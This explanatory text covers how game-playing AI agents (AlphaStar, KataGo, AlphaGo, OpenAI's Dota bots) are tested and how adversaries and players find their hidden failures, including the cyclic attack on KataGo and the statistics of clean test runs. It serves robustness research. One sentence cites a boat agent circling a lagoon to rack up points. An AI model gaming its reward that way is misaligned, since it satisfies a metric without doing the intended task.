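| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The league couldn't discover good StarCraft strategies by itself. Its agents started by imitating human games and received a penalty for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. Human games therefore supplied much of the variety among the opponents the league's agents practiced against.

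After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players. The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft project, views the same trend less favorably. It notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely keep up with the main agents, and argues that the computing power used to train them should have gone elsewhere. An exploiter that fails after limited training may have missed a weakness that a stronger one would find. TStarBot-X let its own exploiters continue training to keep them competitive.

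Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's games against humans didn't directly measure how easily people could exploit it through repeated play. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it and try again, as they could with a publicly available program. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

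## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Unlike AlphaStar, KataGo is public, so anyone can train a program specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing far better than the best humans. Amateurs easily beat the winning program.

### Training an opponent for one program

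Wang and colleagues' program is an adversarial policy, like AlphaStar's main exploiters. Earlier adversarial policies had mostly targeted simulated robots that performed below human level, so they might have succeeded because the robots had limited skill. Limited skill doesn't explain the program's wins against KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level.

Wang and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's training loop. Their adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's moves too would teach it to imitate KataGo.

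The adversary's search also differs from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. When it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search, the adversary instead runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a reply from the network's probabilities. Suppose only one reply defeats a trap, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2 percent. An ordinary search would probably find the reply and reject the trap, but in the adversary's search the trap works about 98 times out of 100.

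This method requires gray-box access, meaning the adversary can submit any position to KataGo's network but can't see its weights. The simulated KataGo chooses moves without searching ahead, unlike the real one. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for each simulated KataGo move, which takes about 4,096 times as much computation if KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move.

The adversary's network starts with random weights, so at first it loses almost every game. It can still learn from lost games because, like KataGo's network, it is trained to predict details such as who will own each point on the board at the end. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a later version whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's visits to as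 many as 131,072 per move.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-center graphics card. That was about 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo's network.

The attack depends on how a game of Go ends. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. People then remove "dead" stones, those still on the board that couldn't have escaped capture. KataGo used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a computer version that instead counts every stone on the board as alive. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color.

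Suppose KataGo has surrounded 100 empty points and the adversary places one hopeless stone among them. By human convention, the stone is removed and KataGo gets 100 points. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the other 99 points count for neither player if they form one connected area that touches both colors. The adversary scattered such stones across KataGo's side of the board and kept one corner for itself. KataGo could have captured them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won with the points in its corner.

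Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that players normally apply these rules only after capturing all dead stones, and that the adversary loses under realistic scoring. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a measure of KataGo's skill at Go. KataGo did make a real mistake under the rules it trained with, but a much narrower one than its 99.9 percent loss rate suggests.

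The attack also worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15 percent of games to the standard version of the attack but 88 percent to the version that simulated KataGo's search.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program, which was otherwise about as strong as before. When they trained a new adversary against the modified program, it learned a completely different attack.

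### The cyclic attack

In Go, stones of the same color connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, with KataGo's stones forming a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, which is so large that losing it decides the game.

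Tseng, McLean and colleagues point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a human could easily prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first. Suppose the inner group has 3 liberties and the ring has 6, with no empty point next to both. KataGo needs three moves to capture the inner group, while the adversary needs six to capture the ring. KataGo can play elsewhere three times and still win the race, but if it does so a fourth time, it loses the ring.

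KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one game it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against KataGo at several levels of search. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't help.

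| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search helps against the attack but isn't a practical defense.

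Search probably helps so little because the same network evaluates the positions that the search reaches. If the value head rates the ring as safe throughout a line of play, the search reveals the danger only when it reaches the capture, and low probabilities from the policy head can keep it from going that deep.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, or about three weeks on 100 graphics cards. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo's network, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10 percent because they estimate that KataGo's training used more. The adversary's network is also much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40.

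The adversary wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. On the Elo scale, a player with that win rate should be about 600 points above the opponent and should also beat everyone the opponent beats. These results are the main evidence that the adversary exploits a specific fault in KataGo, because a program that had become better at Go than KataGo would beat amateurs too.

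Lan and colleagues' objection to the pass attack doesn't apply to this one. The adversary captures the ring during play, so the stones are off the board before scoring. It also trained against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early, and Wang and colleagues checked that none of its wins came from the pass attack.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it kept mispredicting its actual opponents. The adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally have no chance against either program.

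Human players could adapt the attack better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine won one of these games after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

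Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. This suggests that the fault is a general misjudgment of rings, since a trick that relied on the details of KataGo's weights would probably not work against so many programs. It also shows that an attack developed on a public program can work against a closed one such as FineArt.

In a similar experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when it played with 800 visits of search. This kind of training can therefore find weaknesses in at least one program besides KataGo.

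### Extra stones that shouldn't matter

Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one meaningless black stone and one meaningless white stone, and checked whether a program still chose a good move. Their examiner was a strong Go program running 800 playouts per move. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside one player's territory, where people can easily see that it is useless, and changed the examiner's estimate by about as much as a pass would.

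Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning for the player to move in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its estimate if that player chooses move $a$. The tested program plays $a$ in the original position $s$ and $a'$ in the altered position $s'$. The alteration reveals a failure if

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le \eta_1, \qquad |Q(s,a)-V(s)| \le \eta_2, \qquad |Q(s',a')-V(s')| \ge \eta_3$$

where the $\eta$ values are fixed thresholds. The two positions must be about equally good, and the program must play well in the first and badly in the second. For example, the examiner might rate the positions at 90 and 89 percent, while the program's move keeps the chance at 90 percent in the original but lowers it to 30 percent in the altered one. The extra stones could mislead the examiner too, so it also has to consider the best move from the original position.

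With 50 playouts per move, KataGo could be made to play a losing move in 58 percent of a set of games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played against itself. Without search, the success rate was over 90 percent for each program in the study. Amateur players reviewed some of the failures and agreed in 90 percent of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior.

In one position, KataGo should have captured a large white group, but with two extra stones on the board, it saved four of its own stones instead. Its policy head gave the capture such a low probability that the search didn't identify it as a good move within 50 playouts. More playouts generally made such failures harder to find.

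Wang and colleagues doubt that these positions are realistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so an extra stone of its own color implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. An opponent who could place KataGo's stones would also have easier ways to win. The study does show that irrelevant stones can make KataGo misjudge positions, but an opponent may have no way to create such positions, whereas the cyclic adversary reaches its winning positions through legal play.

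### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games to start from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. People later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits.

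Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary against the improved networks for another 1,155 GPU days. The adversary learned a slightly different version of the attack and won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later KataGo networks and tested two other defenses. The table shows their main results alongside the earlier ones. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including the network it started from, with that used to train the KataGo-style network it attacked.

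| Network under attack | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, cyclic positions | new cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, cyclic positions | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, cyclic positions | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, cyclic positions | same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
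| May 2024, cyclic and gift positions | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, cyclic and gift positions | same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
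| Transformer | original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | new cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 network, despite more training on cyclic positions. The two networks faced different adversaries, so this doesn't show that the extra training made the network weaker. The new adversary used a larger, longer ring. A human expert could also repeat the attacks on both networks.

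In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, a KataGo developer explains why adversaries keep finding new versions of the cyclic attack. Cyclic fights vary in ring size, in each group's number of liberties, in whether the inner group is already safe, and in many other ways. Self-play covers ordinary fights reasonably well but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and it has little incentive to look for others after finding one.

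### The gift attack

Most new adversaries found another version of the cyclic attack. To encourage a different attack, Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary discovered what they call the gift attack.

The gift attack relies on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But that capture is illegal because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that was almost certain to be captured survives, and KataGo loses the game because of it.

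KataGo had trained with superko, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. The developer's comment suggests that the network overgeneralizes. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but a different order of moves usually makes them harmless, and superko almost never affects who is winning. In the gift positions, changing the superko setting did not affect the network's predictions.

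The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, a level of play Tseng and colleagues consider well into the superhuman range, but it became less effective as the network searched more. According to the developer, a search can find the mistake easily because it becomes apparent within two or three moves. A ring's capture may take many more moves to become visible.

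### Nine rounds of attack and defense

For their second defense, Tseng and colleagues automated the contest between attackers and defenders. They began with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the network trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing that adversary in 18 percent of the games and itself in the rest. The adversary then trained against the improved network until it won most games or reached a limit on computing power.

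With at least 16 visits, each defended network usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. But in most rounds the next adversary found another version of the cyclic attack. After the ninth round of defense, the ninth adversary still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

Two other adversaries that were not part of the nine rounds also learned cyclic attacks. They won 81 and 91 percent of games against the defended network at 512 visits, but both became much less effective when it searched more. The first won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, and extra training didn't raise that. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high visits too, so the nine rounds provided some protection.

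This protection made the network weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original June 2022 network beat the final defended network in 66 percent of games. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, which limits how many rounds a developer can run.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard based on human play. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over at certain moments and consistently do much better. None of the defended networks meets this standard, because an amateur can handle all the attacks almost every time. To people, the rings from different rounds look much alike and are equally easy to deal with.

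### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and most of the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks use convolutional networks, which process the board by repeatedly combining information from each point with information from its neighbors. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. In a ring of stones, for instance, the network might count the same liberties twice when information passed from stone to stone returns to where it started.

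A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lets every point on the board draw directly on information from every other point. Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go entirely by self-play, using 563 GPU days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took almost five times as much computing power as training the transformer, but most of that went to its earlier training against KataGo. The further training took about 409 GPU days, less than it took to train the transformer.

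The experiment shows that this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The type of network may still matter, and Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. Rings are rare in self-play, which supports this, but the programs share other features, including deep learning itself. A stronger test would compare similar networks trained with and without self-play.

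*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a convolutional network with ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from one million games between strong human players instead of from self-play. The original cyclic adversary then played each network 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. It won 70.4 percent of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent of its 720 games against ResTNet.

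The convolutional network's losses suggest that this weakness can arise without self-play. A shortage of rings in the training games could explain it in both cases, although Ju and colleagues don't report how often rings appear in the human games. The 70 percent loss rate isn't comparable with KataGo's 97 percent, because the adversary didn't have to create the rings itself.

ResTNet's lower loss rate is encouraging, but the study did not train an adversary specifically against it. KataGo's networks also did well against the original adversary until that adversary adapted. In a separate test, the networks predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, with 1 for black and −1 for white. ResTNet's mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. A network that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, so ResTNet must still have been badly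 wrong in some games.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve. According to its training page, its strongest reliably rated network in July 2026 was a large model that outside contributors had released that April. By August, the project had also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights but doesn't mention cyclic attacks.

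The training page's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't show whether the new networks resist such attacks either. The results for ResTNet and for Tseng and colleagues' transformer conflict, and both of those networks are much smaller than the new ones and were trained differently.

Testing the new networks would require another adversary that can adapt to them. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed about 293 GPU days of additional training, or roughly three days on 100 graphics cards. Each training game would require more computation with larger networks, but an attacker could start from the existing adversaries.

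## Why ordinary testing misses failures that players find after release

Developers usually test a game-playing agent by having it play many games and counting how often it fails. Even a long run without failures can miss a fault that appears regularly after release, partly because the public plays far more games than the developers tested.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its games, and the result of one game has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ games in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, such a clean run is very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of

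$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, which gives

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After ten thousand clean games, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million games after release. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million games would take three million clean test games.

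For short runs, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ is more accurate than $3/n$ because it is the exact 95 percent upper limit on the loss rate after $n$ games without a loss. Ten wins in ten games are compatible with a loss rate of up to 26 percent, and two wins in two games are compatible with a rate of up to 78 percent. A single loss in a long run raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

All of this assumes that the failure criterion detects real failures. If the test measured only points, OpenAI's boat could have circled its lagoon in 10,000 test races and passed every one.

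### How release breaks the assumptions

The limit applies only to games like the ones in the test. Let $F(c)$ be the share of games in which the policy fails in situation $c$, and suppose no situation is more than $k$ times as common after release as it was in testing. Then

$$\sum_c p_{\text{release}}(c)\,F(c) \;\le\; k \sum_c p_{\text{test}}(c)\,F(c) \;\le\; \frac{3k}{n}$$

where the last step holds with the same 95 percent confidence as before. If some situations become 100 times as common, 10,000 clean games allow a failure rate of 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. If players create a situation that never came up in testing, no value of $k$ is large enough and the test gives no limit at all.

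Test games may also be less independent than they look. If neither the policy nor the game has any randomness, a test of 10,000 games repeats the same game 10,000 times.

Players remember what worked and tell each other. Suppose a weakness comes up by chance in one game out of 100,000, and the agent loses whenever it does. A test of 10,000 games has a 90 percent chance of missing it. If players never noticed the weakness, the agent would lose about 10 of the next million games to it. But suppose someone works out how to trigger it and posts a recording after the first 100,000 games. If players try the trick in 1 percent of the remaining 900,000 games and it works four times out of five, the agent loses 7,200 games to it, even though its policy hasn't changed.

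### AlphaGo's fourth game

AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, learned Go first from human games and then from self-play. In March 2016 it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo in two ways before its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, reports that the program won all but one of 500 games against other Go programs. It had also beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. One loss in 500 games implies a loss rate of at most about 1 percent, but only against those programs. Chris Maddison, one of the researchers, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the team went to Seoul without knowing how strong AlphaGo was compared with a player of Lee's caliber.

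AlphaGo led for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board. According to Maddison, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of that move at one in 10,000. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* quotes him as adding that the program detected the mistake only at around move 87. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

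The loss surprised spectators more than it did the developers. David Silver, who led the project, said in *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that the team already knew about what it called delusions. In about one game in five, AlphaGo misjudged part of the position and kept misjudging it for tens of moves. Silver had therefore predicted a 4–1 result. At that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in five games is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 percent. DeepMind knew that this kind of failure existed and roughly how often it occurred, but not which positions would trigger it.

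Lee found a failure in AlphaGo in his fourth game, and not entirely by luck. The professional player Michael Redmond, whom Garlock quotes in the *American Go E-Journal*, said Lee had been trying the same strategy since the second game. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework, and invaded it at the last minute. Test games against other programs don't include an opponent who thinks about a loss overnight and returns with a better version of the same plan.

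DeepMind fixed the fault before anyone had publicly established its cause. Soon after the match, Maddison said it was hard to tell which weakness had led to the loss. According to notes in wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Maddison's colleague Aja Huang offered three explanations in a June 2016 talk, two of them with question marks: the right answer lay too deep in the search tree, the value network was weak, or the training set contained too few similar positions. The notes also report that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. Their writer had the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained it for longer.

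The explanations are compatible. A search like the one described earlier gives very few visits to a reply it rates at one in 10,000, so it probably had little chance to find the danger before Lee played the move. That doesn't explain why AlphaGo still misjudged the position for several moves after he played it, which suggests that the value network also contributed.

Silver later told Communications of the ACM, in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, that the team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions. AlphaZero judged all of them correctly after enough self-play, with no special training on them. This is good evidence that more training can remove known faults, but much weaker evidence that few faults remained, because the positions were chosen for an earlier program's mistakes. KataGo also passes this kind of test. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports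 that it keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. Yet amateurs can still beat KataGo with the cyclic attack.

The fifth game showed that judging failures by eye can also produce false alarms. The team had just seen one delusion and became convinced that AlphaGo was having another. The developers realized only in the last few moves that its estimate had been right all along and that it was winning.

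### The one-on-one Dota bot

In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot for Dota 2, a video game in which players control characters called heroes and try to destroy the other side's buildings. The full game has five players on each side, but this bot played a one-on-one version that also appears in some tournaments. It learned mostly by playing against itself, with a small amount of what OpenAI calls coaching.

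OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the testing in unusual detail. The developers rated successive versions by simulating games between them, and brought in human testers of increasing strength. They then arranged matches with professionals in the week of The International, the game's annual championship:

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, former professional | 3–0 |
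| 7 | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL, top one-on-one player | 6–0 |
| 11 | Dendi, former world champion | 2–0 |

On August 11, OpenAI announced that the bot had gone undefeated against many top professionals that week. The bot hadn't lost a match, but it had lost a game to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, an item that heals its owner, much earlier than usual. He lured the bot into a fight it would normally have won and then healed himself.

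The cause was easy to find, because the bots could train with only a few dozen item combinations that OpenAI had approved, and none of them included an early wand. In the notation used for training levels, the early-wand combination had $p(c) = 0$. OpenAI added it to the list and continued training. SumaiL later noticed that the bot had learned to cast a spell from outside its opponent's field of view. This stops the opponent's wand from charging, a rule the developers hadn't known about.

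The bot also changed from day to day, so each result applied to a version that would soon be replaced. SumaiL called the August 10 version unbeatable after losing six games to it. He then went 2–1 against the previous day's version, apparently winning two games against a bot that had just beaten Arteezy ten times in a row. The exact limit shows that a bot with ten straight wins could still lose often enough to make this result plausible, even without accounting for differences between how SumaiL and Arteezy play.

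OpenAI also set the bot up at an event at the championship and invited players to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three ways to win:

- **Creep pulling.** Creeps are small computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy's buildings. A player can attract them as they appear and make them give chase. After several rounds of this, dozens of creeps are following the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually falls.
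- **Early speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, make the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. This allows a quick first kill, and the player needs only one more.
- **Early spells.** A skilled player can kill the bot at the start by landing three to five area attacks in quick succession.

OpenAI published the list on August 16, five days after the announcement. In the post, it doesn't report how many of the 1,000 games the players won or how the tricks passed between players, so it's hard to say how fast they spread. But they clearly weren't limited to one expert. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed the early spells, the only method OpenAI describes as needing a lot of skill. The professionals the bot had beaten that week were mostly rated above 7,000.

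OpenAI suggests that the bot can become confused in situations very unlike those it has seen, and that the fix would be similar to the one for the magic wand. This explanation fits creep pulling and the unusual items, but it's less convincing for the early spells, where the players may simply have been more accurate than the bot's training opponents. OpenAI describes no experiments that would distinguish between these explanations. Not every strange plan worked. One player tried unsuccessfully to distract the bot by rushing it with a courier, a unit that normally carries items.

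### OpenAI Five's public weekend

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the five-a-side game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month training run. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, and they played against the latest policy in 80 percent of games and against older ones in the rest. The training program varied the heroes and items at random so that the policy would meet many different situations. Both sides could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use a few items.

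An early test showed how much starting conditions could matter. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won its first two games against a team of very strong players, most of whom had played professionally. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it, and the humans won (OpenAI, 2018). Losing with bad heroes isn't necessarily a fault, but the first two games couldn't have shown how the policy would perform with them.

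By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played many amateurs and professional teams, and its developers had measured its progress against a fixed pool of earlier agents. It beat its 2018 version in 99.9 percent of games. On April 13 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The developers had moved it to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before that match, so most of its previous results came from a slightly different game.

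After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies would beat its one-on-one bot, but that it didn't know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. To find out, it ran a public test called Arena from the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 percent, against 3,193 teams.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win took 459 games, or six hours and nine minutes. If OpenAI had stopped just before that win, the $3/n$ rule would have put the loss rate at no more than about 0.65 percent. The final loss rate was 0.58 percent, so the rule worked well for the average loss rate.

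The average includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins for OpenAI Five. Some players left right after the heroes were chosen, and a few probably had technical trouble. Without those games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a loss rate of 1.0 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because people mostly left games they were losing.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses were spread across opponents. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one of them beat it ten times.

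| Teams | Number of teams | Games won against OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| The most successful team | 1 | 10 |
| Other teams with at least one win | 28 | 32 |
| Teams without a win | 3,164 | 0 |

Twenty-eight teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row, which doesn't fit OpenAI's totals.) Strong players having a good day could explain the single wins, but not one team's ten wins. Arena was open for 78 hours, enough time to play about 100 games of 45 minutes without a break. At the agent's average loss rate, a team that played all 100 would be expected to win 0.6 of them.

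GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games, but this is weaker evidence of concentration than the ten wins, which chance can't plausibly explain. Choosing teams because they won makes their win rates look high. For example, a team that won one of its four games has a 25 percent win rate.

*OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, a secondhand news account, attributes the team's ten wins to consistent split-pushing, in which players attack in separate parts of the map instead of fighting as a group. This is plausible because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, according to Berner and colleagues. But their paper doesn't analyze the 42 losses, and nobody appears to have replayed the strategy under controlled conditions, so split-pushing is a reasonable guess with much less support than the explanation for Pajkatt's wand.

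### Was the testing good enough for a game?

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, found the Arena results reassuring. He told GamesBeat that the Dota community had teamed up to catalog every weakness, and that nobody had found the easy exploits that defeat hand-programmed bots. His argument is a serious one, because thousands of motivated people shared ideas for a weekend and OpenAI Five still won 99 percent of the games they finished. Under the same conditions, players had found three repeatable exploits against the one-on-one bot. A game company would probably be happy with a computer opponent that strong, and might prefer one that people could beat a little more often.

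Whether the testing was adequate depends on the claim it has to support. The results from before Arena were good evidence that OpenAI Five could beat nearly any human team, and Arena confirmed it. *More on Dota 2* and the 2019 announcement set a harder standard, which was whether a player with a clever strategy could reliably beat the agent. The match against OG is very little evidence on that question, and the 99.4 percent win rate is weaker evidence than the record of one team. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) fairly cites the 99.4 percent as a sign of superhuman ability, but the figure does not measure the chance that a determined opponent fails.

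A different opponent could also produce a very different loss rate. After Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of their software, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games. This result shows that a loss rate means little without a description of the players, although losing to a better player isn't itself a hidden failure.

The losses were also rare partly because Arena was short. OpenAI retired its agent from competition afterward, so the other 3,192 teams never got to study and copy the ten wins. Lee played only five games against AlphaGo. KataGo, by contrast, had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues' adversary found the cyclic attack. Even years of public play can miss a fault like that one, and a deliberate search for failures is more likely to find it.

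## Automated search for failures

Random test games mostly repeat situations that the agent already handles well. Automated search uses a program to pick tests in which a failure looks likely. Training the adversaries that beat KataGo is one example, but it took hundreds or thousands of GPU days. Many other methods change only the starting situation of an episode, which usually takes much less compute.

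### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed the basic method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested a simulated humanoid that started each episode in a random posture and failed if it fell. After almost 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of producing even one fall, which is more than training took.

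The final agent falls so rarely that its runs provide almost no data on which postures are dangerous. Earlier versions fell much more often, and the training log contained their starting postures and results. Uesato and colleagues used this log to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting posture and the stage of training. To test the final agent, their program draws a batch of random postures and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this with new batches until the agent falls.

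They also tested a driving agent on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. For each task, the table shows the median and range, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes until the first failure.

| Agent | Random starts | Starts that failed in training | Starts chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | same as random | 5 (3 to 11) |
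| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the median humanoid agent, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Retesting agents on postures that had made them fall during training was also usually faster than random testing, but an agent can learn to handle those postures and still have the underlying weakness. One of the five humanoid agents no longer fell when retested on any of its old postures.

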